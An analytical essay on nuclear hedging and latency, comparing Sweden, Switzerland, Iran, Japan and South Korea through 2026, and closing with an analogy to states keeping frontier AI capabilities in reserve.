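The most attractive argument for waiting is that it gives governments time to learn. Swedish officers lost some of their enthusiasm when American doctrine changed and the services worked out who would pay. The Swiss parliament learned from the Mirage affair how wrong a military estimate could be. But further study can also lead planners to want more weapons. Sweden's device group eventually recommended a hundred weapons, and the Swiss plans grew from 50 bombs to 400 warheads. In both countries, the people who came to doubt the project were mostly those who were not working on it or who would have lost money to it.

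Delay can also work against a weapon's supporters, though it helps whichever side is gaining support. In his 2013 comparison, Jonter proposes that the long and complicated effort to fit a weapon into a civil programme gave opponents in Sweden and Switzerland time to organise. This describes Sweden well. Swiss opponents organised too, but voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons in 1962 by almost two to one, and the project then lost its cabinet funding rather than its public support. India is the clearest counterexample, since years of hedging there ended with a consensus for the bomb.

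Argentina and Brazil offer the best support for the bargaining argument. Both stayed outside the NPT in the 1970s and 1980s and developed enrichment, partly in secret. Narang attributes the interest in weapons to fringe elements in their armed forces. Each country wanted an end to doubt about the other's programme, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear material. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Sweden bargained less successfully, since it signed the NPT without the test ban it had asked for in 1962.

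The South American agreement also gave both governments a dignified way out. They had objected that the NPT favoured the states that already had the bomb, and they could accept inspection by a neighbour before they accepted the treaty. The NPT gave Sweden's Social Democrats a similar way out. But a state may give up its programme without one if the pressure is strong enough. In the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee of South Korea started a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States objected and called its civil nuclear co-operation and the alliance into question, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

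### How waiting might keep the weapon within reach

Postponing a decision on nuclear weapons can still end in a bomb, because organisations that keep the option open tend to go on doing so. In the 1950s French governments avoided a formal decision for several years while their atomic energy agency built reactors and a plutonium plant at Marcoule. By the time ministers decided, much of the expensive work was under way, and France tested a bomb in 1960. Narang's theory wrongly predicts that France, as a NATO member, would hedge and bargain with Washington. Sweden postponed in a similar way, but AB Atomenergi wanted to make electricity and nobody ordered the reactor that the weapon needed.

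The AAA is a much weaker example of the same tendency, because it survived for years without a minister who believed in it. FOA's turn to disarmament work shows that such an institution can also change its purpose.

Enrichment and reprocessing plants are harder to give up once built than when they are only planned. Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear weapons but kept enriching. Fuhrmann and Tkach cite a 2010 study that found only five non-nuclear states able to make nuclear fuel in large-scale plants, including Argentina and Brazil. Sweden could easily dispose of its few hundred grams of plutonium because it had never built a production plant. Some countries do close their plants. Of the 31 that have had one, only 22 were operating any in 1987, the peak year for the number of plants. But some of the other nine started later, so the data do not give a simple rate of closure.

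Suspicion could entrench a capability by leading a neighbour to hedge in return. The German attaché's request for the Swiss studies in 1985 is a mild example. The sanctions that Mehta and Whitlark found suggest that outsiders treat latent states as a danger, although sanctions can also persuade a government to stop. Argentina and Brazil reduced their suspicion of each other through mutual inspection, without closing their enrichment plants. A rival may care more about openness than capability, at least where both governments already want better relations.

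The last worry is that a state can restart quickly, and Taiwan is the best evidence for it. American pressure ended Taiwanese work on reprocessing in the late 1970s. In the 1980s Taiwan's scientists began to build another facility, although Taiwan had been a member of the NPT since 1970. A senior official of the nuclear institute then fled to the United States, and in 1988 Washington made Taiwan close its main research reactor. South Korean scientists also returned to forbidden work in 1982, six years after the French sale collapsed. They separated a small quantity of plutonium, which Seoul disclosed only in 2004.

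Neither Taiwan nor South Korea had been openly postponing a decision. Narang classes Taiwan as a hider, and in both places scientists worked under the protection of an ally that was trying to stop them. These cases show that a renunciation made under pressure can leave the people and the motive in place. They are weaker evidence about a parliament that debates the question in public for ten years and loses interest. A restart can also fail. According to *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, from the Russian research institute PIR Center, South Korea today has neither enrichment nor reprocessing facilities.

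### Why the comparison cannot show what waiting caused

A government that badly needs a bomb and can build one usually does, and a government with no interest doesn't start. Hedgers fall in between, with real but limited demand for the weapon. Limited demand makes a state more likely both to wait and to renounce the weapon, so waiting and renunciation would be correlated even if waiting had no effect. Narang makes this point about technical hedgers, who he says are more likely to forswear weapons because they did not want them much. Fuhrmann and Tkach similarly caution that they found a correlation between latent capability and fewer disputes but did not establish that one causes the other.

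The sample is also very small. Sweden, Switzerland and India are the hard hedgers most useful for this question, and two of the three renounced. Those two, Sweden and Switzerland, are hardly independent cases. Both were neutral European democracies that faced the same Soviet threat and depended on the same American suppliers, and they signed the NPT within fifteen months of each other. If the treaty or American policy caused both renunciations, the second case adds little evidence to the first.

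Levite also argued in his original article that gaps in the evidence might have skewed earlier theories, and in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (Levite 2019) he again held that progress depends on obtaining good primary documents. The best documents come from states that have stopped hedging. Sweden opened its archives partly to prove to inspectors that the work was over, and no state that is still hedging has a reason to do the same. Historians therefore know most about the hedges that ended in renunciation, and Sweden is the model case partly because it is the best documented.

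A better test would need a delay unrelated to how much a government wanted the weapon. Sweden's slow reactors come closest to providing one. If engineering and prices made them late, as Jonter's account implies, Sweden had to wait regardless of what its politicians wanted, and the decline in support during that wait is evidence that waiting matters.

Narang argues that governments choose a strategy first and then look for the technology to carry it out, and that foreign supply or scientific competence has rarely been a serious constraint. On that view, Sweden's reactors were late for weapons purposes because nobody with authority wanted the plutonium enough to order a reactor for it. The records partly support both this explanation and one based on supply and technical constraints. Swedish ministers had no control over cheap American uranium or the problems of the heavy-water design, but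 they chose not to order a separate weapons reactor.

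## Nuclear hedging tested, 2003–2026

Iran, Japan and South Korea have each kept some ability to acquire nuclear weapons for decades, and all three are non-nuclear members of the NPT. Iran went furthest towards a weapon, and Israel and the United States have gone to war with it twice since June 2025. Japan owns tens of tonnes of plutonium but has never started to build a bomb. South Korea has no plant that makes fissile material, although most of its citizens tell pollsters they want the country to have its own nuclear weapons. Sweden gave up the option half a century ago, joined NATO in 2024 and now trains alongside French nuclear bombers.

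### Iran's enrichment as something to trade

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA investigated Iran's covert nuclear work from then until 2015 (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025, *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*). American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted a weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Iran paused enrichment at about the same time, under an agreement with Britain, France and Germany, but the talks that followed went badly, and in April 2006 it announced that it had produced its first low-enriched uranium.

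Iran has always said that it enriches uranium for peaceful purposes. Whatever its motive, its enrichment plants became its main bargaining chip. In 2005 the Europeans wanted Iran to give up enrichment entirely. By 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges and was enriching some uranium to 20 per cent. The United States and five other powers settled for limits on enrichment and lifted most of their nuclear sanctions in return in January 2016. This fits Volpe's argument that a state can win concessions by promising not to build nuclear weapons. But sanctions cost Iran much of its oil income before it got the better offer.

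Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran could for fifteen years enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. For ten years it could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, all at Natanz. It had to stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, and let inspectors follow its uranium from the mine onwards. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Building the bomb would have taken additional time.

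### Enrichment after the American withdrawal

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018 and restored US sanctions. Iran waited a year and then broke the agreement's limits one at a time, usually announcing the steps in advance. It enriched uranium beyond the 3.67 per cent limit in July 2019, to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. It also ended the extra inspections it had accepted under the agreement.

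A state that has enriched uranium to 60 per cent has done almost all the work needed to reach the 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. Natural uranium has about 7 atoms of uranium-235 in every 1,000, and enrichment raises that share by removing the others. If no uranium-235 is lost on the way, a plant has to remove about 809 of the other 993 atoms to reach 3.67 per cent, 988 to reach 60 per cent and 992 to reach 90 per cent.

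| | Limit under the 2015 agreement | Before the attacks of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | 3.67% | 60% |
| Stock | 300 kg of low-enriched hexafluoride | 440.9 kg of uranium at 60%, and far more at lower levels |
| Centrifuges | 5,060 enriching | Nearly 22,000 at three sites |
| Time to enrich uranium for one bomb | At least a year | One or two weeks, by an American estimate of July 2024 |

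Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* cites an IAEA yardstick of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per weapon. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. In November 2024, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) found in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that Iran could make more weapon-grade uranium than it could three months earlier.

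Yet American intelligence agencies told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon. If that was right, Iran was still hedging, though much closer to a weapon than Sweden or Switzerland ever were. Iran also faced the difficulty Volpe describes. Each new centrifuge model gave it more to trade, but also gave its engineers knowledge that no agreement could remove, which made a promise to stop less reassuring.

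### The attacks and what inspectors know now

The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, whose text the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, gives this chronology. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because since 2019 it had failed to co-operate fully over undeclared material at several places. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on the morning of 13 June, but Israel began bombing before they could go. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended two days later.

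*Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (2026), a study of the episode, points out that non-compliance has no agreed definition. The term appears in neither the NPT nor the safeguards agreements. The finding of non-compliance gave no state a legal right to attack, but it came one day before the bombing and inevitably looked like a step towards it.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, estimated that the bombing put nearly 22,000 centrifuges out of action (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) also lists among the losses a centrifuge factory and the plants that processed natural uranium and made uranium metal. But the uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's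 *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iranian officials said afterwards that the country was no longer enriching uranium.

Iran suspended co-operation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but later that month earlier UN sanctions came back into force, and on 20 November Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Their opening strike killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, according to JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile*. By November most of the fighting had stopped, but there was no settlement, and the US Navy was still blockading Iranian ports.

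Before the attacks, inspectors could state the size of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent to a tenth of a kilogram, but now they cannot say where it is. In its November report the IAEA wrote that it could not conclude that all of Iran's declared material had remained in peaceful use, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency lacked the evidence to rule out diversion, but did not claim that any had taken place. Inspectors had seen only the power station at Bushehr, in September. They had still not visited the Isfahan plant, and did not know exactly where it was or whether it held any uranium. Diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels that was among the targets in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).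 The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the stock was still near there.

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The next day, Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, reported resistance in the Council. Iran refuses to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites while Trump threatens more attacks, and its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, wants the IAEA to condemn the earlier attacks first. Iran's mission in Vienna claims that information from inspectors could help an enemy choose targets. This argument is convenient for a government with something to hide, but it is not absurd after two bombing campaigns.

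Enriched uranium is still Iran's main bargaining asset. Washington wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its stock and not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi says Iran will negotiate about the stock but not send it abroad. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the national security council, said in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) that Iran would not remove "a single atom". The stock has become harder to bargain with, because no negotiating partner can check its size until inspectors return.

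### Did the hedge invite the attack?

Israel and the United States struck Iran in 2025 and again in 2026, despite the fear that it might respond by building a bomb. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a partisan editorial, argues that Iran's uranium stockpile was the reason for the strikes. The targets support that for 2025, since they included all of Iran's main enrichment plants. Nobody bombed Iran from 2016 to 2018, when it had the same scientists but a small stockpile under close inspection.

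But the hedge was not the only cause of the attacks on Iran. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia allied to Iran, and damaged Iran's air defences, so an attack in 2025 was much less dangerous for the attacker than it would have been a few years earlier. The hedge explains the war of 2026 less well, because most of the enrichment plants were already in ruins. The missing uranium may have been one reason for that war, but the opening strike killed the head of state, which suggests that the attackers had wider aims. Israel also bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, before Iraq had any real capability, so staying far from a bomb does not guarantee safety either.

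Fuhrmann argues that latent deterrence works only if an opponent believes both the threat to arm and the promise to refrain, which explains the failure of Iran's hedge fairly well. Israel evidently thought it could destroy the plants before Iran could use them. It also did not trust Iran to refrain, and had little reason to while Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which had no evident civil use, was growing. On this evidence, the hedge became dangerous when Iran was close enough to a bomb to alarm its enemies but still needed plants that they could attack.

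The attacks have also strengthened the Iranians who want a weapon. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, described the change in an article in *Middle East Policy*. In September 2026 a member of parliament called for nuclear tests as soon as possible, and 32 former officials demanded immediate withdrawal from the NPT. In October another member said ten bills for withdrawal were under review. Mousavian thinks those who want a weapon are wrong, because Iran would invite another attack during the months or years before it had a weapon that could deter one. This seems the best argument against rushing to build a bomb, and the events of 2025 support it.

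The government has not adopted the change. Rezaei told Al Jazeera in September that the doctrine of avoiding weapons still stood but that leaving the treaty was possible, according to Iranian state media (Press TV, *Iran’s nuclear doctrine not changed, but NPT withdrawal possible*, 2026). In November Araghchi said much the same and added that Russia and China opposed a change (Naharnet, *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine*, 2026). Officials who say "up to this point" and "for now" are deferring a decision, as Erlander's government did, but the threat to Sweden was receding during that deferral.

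### Japan's plutonium

Japan has kept its option longer than Iran and has far more material. In 1969, the year Switzerland set up its committee on threshold status, a policy paper for Japan's foreign ministry recommended not acquiring nuclear weapons for the time being but always keeping the economic and technical potential to make them. The paper stayed secret for decades, and no government has adopted it as policy. In public, Japan has followed the three non-nuclear principles of 1967, which are not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let others bring them in.

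At the end of 2025 Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, 9.9 in Japan and 34.5 abroad. The secretary general of a Chinese arms control association gave these figures to the Russian agency TASS in a summary of an August 2026 report by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, according to 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*. A year earlier the total was the same, but 8.6 tonnes were in Japan and 35.8 abroad, so about 1.3 tonnes seem to have moved to Japan.

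China's ambassador in Moscow, Zhang Hanhui, said that Japan's plutonium stock would make some 5,500 warheads, according to TASS's *Japan has enough plutonium to make 5.500 nuclear warheads*. This is the whole 44.4 tonnes divided by 8 kilograms, the IAEA's figure for one weapon. By the same measure, the plutonium on Japanese soil would make about 1,200. It comes from power reactors, so it is poorly suited to weapons, though not useless. Even a tenth of the domestic stock would make a larger arsenal than Sweden ever planned, so despite the exaggeration, Japan already has the material and its difficulty would be building the weapon.

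It is hard to say whether Japan's plutonium is a hedge or is left over from an energy policy. Japan began reprocessing to make fuel for breeder reactors, which would have reduced its dependence on imports. The prototype failed, and the recycling plan has stalled, according to Antena 3's *Japonia a repornit cea mai mare centrală nucleară din lume*, a Romanian version of an Associated Press report. Only 15 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the Fukushima accident in 2011 have restarted, so few are available to burn the plutonium. The cooling pools for spent fuel are almost 80 per cent full.

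The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, was supposed to open in 1997. In 2024 its operator postponed completion for the 27th time, to the business year ending in March 2027. At full capacity the plant could separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, though the government promised in 2018 to let it separate only as much as reactors can use. Cancelling the plant would cause immediate problems, because the host prefecture agreed to store the country's spent fuel on the understanding that the plant would process it. Japan has thus kept its plutonium programme partly out of inertia, which also kept the Swiss committee in existence.

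The political commitment has become less firm. In December 2025 a senior official who advises the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said he personally thought Japan should have nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, urged the Japanese to debate the weapons more openly (Johnson 2026, *Japan ‘cannot avoid’ nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*), and the government was considering a revision of the three principles. Japan could revise them without building its own bomb. Dropping only the promise to keep out other countries' weapons would let American ones in, which would strengthen the protection that makes a national weapon unnecessary. In an Asahi newspaper poll in April, 75 per cent wanted to keep the principles and 21 per cent wanted to revise them.

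China and Russia have objected strongly to the idea of Japan acquiring nuclear weapons. At the NPT review conference in spring 2026, the Chinese delegation called Japanese nuclear armament a real threat, according to the *People's Daily*, and in July the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reported concern in both countries. Neither has attacked Japan the way Israel attacked Iran. An attack on Japan would be far more dangerous, because its ally, the United States, has nuclear weapons, and far harder to justify, because inspectors account for Japan's plutonium every year.

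### South Korea asks for permission

South Korean support for a national weapon is high and has lasted. A survey for the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found 71 per cent in favour in 2022, and the Asan Institute in Seoul found 76 per cent in 2025. Specialists are less keen. In a survey of South Korean academics, officials and other experts, reported in 2024 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, only 34 per cent wanted the weapon and 53 per cent did not. The public may not be thinking about sanctions or the loss of the alliance, which survey questions seldom mention. Even so, the trend is the opposite of that in Sweden, where support fell from 40 per cent to 17 in eight years. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and has been adding to its arsenal ever since, so South Koreans faced a growing threat while they waited.

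President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea said in January 2023 that his country could acquire its own nuclear weapons quickly if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later, he and President Joe Biden announced closer consultation on the use of American nuclear weapons, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. Yoon had obtained this consultation by mentioning an option that South Korea lacked the enrichment and reprocessing plants to carry out. His successor, Lee Jae Myung, does not seek a national weapon but wants the right to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel.

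South Korea may not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel without American consent, under a civil nuclear agreement called the 123 Agreement. In November 2025 Lee and Trump issued a joint statement that covered South Korea's request for this consent and American approval of South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. It came with a South Korean promise to invest 350 billion dollars in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Delegations held a first round of talks in June 2026. They planned a second for July but had still not set a date in October, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). A vice foreign minister told parliament that the investments were "closely linked to security matters".

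On 29 October an American official in Seoul saw "opportunities for collaboration" on enrichment and reprocessing but also many unsettled issues (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*). The next day a South Korean presidential official said that the security talks were still on hold (The Korea Times, *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action*, 2026). A Korea Times editorial, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), complained that Washington would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium but not South Korea, an ally.

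South Korea has civil reasons for its request, since it runs more than twenty reactors on imported fuel. But an enrichment plant would shorten its breakout time more than anything else it could build. Fuel for the submarines could also go uninspected for years. In September 2026 Seoul notified the IAEA that it wanted to discuss Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, which lets a state take nuclear material out of normal inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as a ship's reactor. This is legal, and Australia is negotiating a similar arrangement, but if many states used it, some uranium would always be outside inspection.

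Like Sweden in the 1950s, South Korea has a strong civil industry, and the parts of a weapons programme it lacks are the plants that produce fissile material. Sweden did not order such plants, whereas South Korea is seeking some of them and needs American consent. American control has limited South Korea's weapons option without reducing demand for it.

### Sweden borrows protection

Before joining NATO in March 2024, Sweden relied on many separate agreements with other countries, according to *Small States Series. Sweden in Turbulent Times* (2026), published by the Estonian research centre ICDS. Erlander ruled out American or British nuclear weapons in 1963 because they would violate neutrality. That objection no longer applies, and Swedish ministers now discuss whose nuclear weapons might protect the country.

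On 2 March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed "forward deterrence", under which French aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons could deploy to bases around Europe. Ten states have joined, including Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland. *Sweden exercises with French nuclear forces*, published by the Polish defence site Defence24, describes the first Franco-Swedish exercise, held in northern Sweden from 16 to 18 November. French Rafales flew with Swedish Gripens, without nuclear weapons. Gripens had also taken part in NATO's nuclear exercise in October.

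After Macron met the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, on 31 August, the Russian agency Interfax, citing a Swedish newspaper, reported that Sweden was considering hosting French nuclear weapons. The remarks it quoted show only that Sweden wanted to join the scheme. In a July poll reported in AiF's *Более 60% шведов не хотят размещения иностранного ядерного оружия в стране* (2026), more than 60 per cent of Swedes opposed hosting foreign nuclear weapons. Russia's ambassador in Stockholm, Sergey Belyaev, has said that Moscow will take the possibility into account, according to *Russia to Factor Possible Nuclear Weapons on Swedish Soil* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Soviet Union reacted in much the same way to Switzerland's 1958 declaration.

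The main weakness of the scheme for Sweden is that France alone would decide whether to use its weapons. Dagens PS's *Sverige kan bli kärnvapenkompis med en Putin-kramare*, a critical Swedish article, notes that Marine Le Pen leads the polls for the 2027 French presidential election and that analysts doubt whether allies could rely on her. Such worries could revive interest in a national or Nordic weapon. Wennstrom, for example, has proposed restarting the old programme, but the government has chosen French and American protection instead.

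If Sweden changed its mind, it would have little of its old programme to restart. It has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and the people who worked on the weapon have retired or died. It does have power reactors, a fuel factory, modern aircraft, FOA's old reports and several thousand tonnes of spent fuel containing plutonium. FOA's 1965 estimate of five and a half years is still a useful guide. It assumed an experienced team and a purpose-built reactor. Sweden would now have to train the team, though it could learn from sixty years of published science and might save time by reprocessing spent fuel. A restart in much less than five years looks unlikely without foreign help. Sweden would also have to leave the NPT or break it, and would probably lose its imported fuel and its allies' support.

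### The four cases compared

| | Iran | Japan | South Korea | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected? | Only at Bushehr since the new war | Yes, fully | Yes, with talks on submarine fuel | Yes, fully |
| Openly stated? | Enrichment is open; officials deny wanting a weapon but mention leaving the NPT | Official policy rejects a weapon; some officials now discuss one | Government rejects a weapon; a former president raised it | No national option; open co-operation with France |
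| Material | 440.9 kg of uranium at 60%, location unverified | 44.4 tonnes of plutonium, 9.9 of them in Japan | Spent fuel, nothing separated | Spent fuel, nothing separated |
| Reaction of rivals | Sanctions, then two wars | Protests from China and Russia | American limits; little from rivals so far | A Russian warning about French weapons |

The amount of nuclear material a country holds does not predict how other governments react. By the IAEA's measures, the plutonium inside Japan would make over a hundred times as many weapons as Iran's uranium, yet it has brought Japan only complaints. Inspection explains part of the difference, since it gives other governments some hope of a warning. It cannot explain all of it, because inspectors were still visiting Iran's declared plants the week before Israel bombed them. Japan also has a powerful ally and no enemy who expects it to use a bomb.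 Japan has the advantage on all three points, and four cases are too few to separate their effects.

Unlike Sweden, the three present hedgers have not moved further from nuclear weapons over time. All three had legally renounced the weapon by joining the NPT by 1976, yet people in each country now discuss it more freely than they did ten years ago. Their neighbours have become more threatening, and Iran and Japan have kept the plants. When the Russian threat returned, Sweden had allies to turn to and almost no weapons programme of its own left to revive.

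## States that hold frontier AI options in reserve

FOA's estimates from the 1960s are still useful because a bomb that worked then would work now. But frontier AI systems, those near the best available at a given time, fall behind within months. Some policy researchers nevertheless want countries to keep frontier AI within reach without having it, and some take the idea from nuclear latency.

A state can hold frontier AI in reserve in two ways. It can refrain from training or deploying a frontier system although it is able to, or, if it has no such system, it can keep the chips, staff, data and energy that would let it catch up.

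Training an AI system and deploying one are separate abilities. A developer first pretrains a model on huge amounts of text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips, then improves it through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The result is a file of numbers called parameters or weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and some developers let anyone download the file. These open-weight models let a state deploy a fairly advanced system that it could not have trained, whereas no supplier ever offered Sweden a nuclear weapon on such terms.

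No government openly holds back from building a frontier system that it could build. The companies with the best models are in the United States and China, and neither country's government has chosen to do without them. The closest examples are two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both delayed training in 2026.

A more common aim is to keep the means to catch up. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) call this "AI latency" in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*. They want Europe to be able to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis, and their clearest nuclear example is Japan.

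Sweden and Europe have different motives for keeping an option in reserve. Sweden's planners thought the country could afford a weapon, but its politicians argued about whether they wanted one. European governments do want frontier AI, but Ward-Jackson and McBride think that competing for it would take more capital, energy and research than Europe can find. Their proposal resembles Narang's insurance hedging, although they do not use the term. The difference is that Europe would be insuring itself against losing a supplier rather than an ally.

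### What governments are paying for

Britain's AI sovereignty plan is worth £1.1 billion, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*. On 2 December 2026 ministers announced the first contracts from a £180 million procurement scheme for British AI companies. Under these contracts, Arondite will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems, and Doubleword aims to make the state's computing more efficient and cheaper, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

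The state also buys shares. In November a government fund called Sovereign AI joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a British chip designer. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* presents this as a way to depend less on fragile overseas supply chains. The other investors include CapitalG, owned by Google's parent company, so American money is partly funding this effort to reduce dependence on other countries. Later that month the fund invested in Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for training military AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund*.

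In June the startup Cosine signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to create Lumen Sovereign, a national model for Britain that Cosine plans to train on the national supercomputer Isambard-AI (Constantin 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). Britain also has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models for dangerous capabilities.

Other countries have narrower programmes. Canada began one in April 2026 to create domestically owned computing capacity. Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION programme further trains open-weight models such as Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen. Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend it as an example to follow because it has built real skill without trying to match the leaders.

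The British announcements describe industrial policy and don't mention holding back. Any ability to catch up would be a by-product, as weapons plutonium was meant to be in Ljunggren's 1945 plan. Ward-Jackson and McBride argue that the money would not be wasted in peacetime, because engineers who adapt models also strengthen the economy. Magnusson made nearly the same argument for Swedish reactors ten years after Ljunggren's plan.

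The Swedish case suggests a weakness in relying on companies to keep a frontier AI option open. Sweden's military option could advance no faster than its civil reactors, and nobody ordered the one reactor that was needed only for a weapon. Britain's contractors keep the intellectual property they create and will presumably develop what their customers want. A company that makes computing cheaper has no more reason to prepare for a frontier training run than AB Atomenergi had to build a reactor for weapons plutonium.

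### What a middle power might keep

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that countries without their own frontier models will bear the risks of AI and get few of the benefits. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he proposes that they build such models together. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, by contrast, advises leaders to secure access to other people's models and data centres rather than try to own them all. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, treats some dependence as unavoidable and a state's strategy as a matter of choosing suppliers, spreading its risk among them and negotiating terms.

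Ward-Jackson works at the Tony Blair Institute, but he and McBride propose a middle course between access and ownership. They rule out building an independent European digital industry, citing an estimate that it would cost 300 billion dollars and take ten years. Instead, a group of willing countries would run a permanent programme to adapt open-weight models and to distil them, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The countries would share computing power and data located in Europe, and keep people who understood every stage from data to deployment. Their governments would practise switching between suppliers so they could replace a model in a crisis.

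The participants would also agree in advance on what counted as a crisis. Ward-Jackson and McBride mention sudden export restrictions and the loss of access to models that important industries use. They want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, the promise of collective defence, because a group that could not agree on the trigger would be unable to act when it most needed to.

Switzerland's experience supports their worry but casts some doubt on their remedy. In 1960 France's first nuclear test met the condition a Swiss official had set for considering nuclear weapons, and the cabinet did not act. Governments can reinterpret such a condition once it is met. A supplier's cut-off would be harder to ignore, however, because it would affect hospitals and companies the same day, whereas the French test changed nothing in daily Swiss life.

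### Chips, sabotage and defensive research

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports that scholars who compare AI to nuclear weapons accept that AI differs in being a general-purpose technology. They value the nuclear case mainly as a precedent for a technology that forced radical changes in strategy.

Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material. They are expensive, few factories can make the best ones, and exporters can slow another country's progress by refusing to sell them. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by O'Keefe that the review describes, builds on this and is modelled on Atoms for Peace. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and jointly restrict essential inputs to states that stayed out. In Sweden, cheap American fuel did more than any refusal to sell to draw the civil programme away from reactors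 that could have made plutonium. Cheap access to American models may discourage countries from building their own in the same way, though that is an inference from one case.

The comparison is weaker on what inspectors could measure. They can tell weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel, but chips have no such grades. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that uses the same chips to serve customers, improve its models and make them safer. A state with large civil data centres could therefore switch them to frontier training without building anything, whereas Sweden would have needed years to build its reactor and reprocessing plant.

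Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI with nuclear deterrence. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They describe a regime of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous capabilities from rogue actors and using AI to strengthen national economies and armed forces.

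A middle power with a modest reserve has little to fear from such a regime, because nobody would mistake the reserve for a bid for dominance. Iran's experience suggests that the danger comes later, when a state is close enough to alarm its rivals but still depends on plants they can reach. Data centres are large, hard to hide and easy to damage, and Iranian strikes have already put some in the Middle East out of service.

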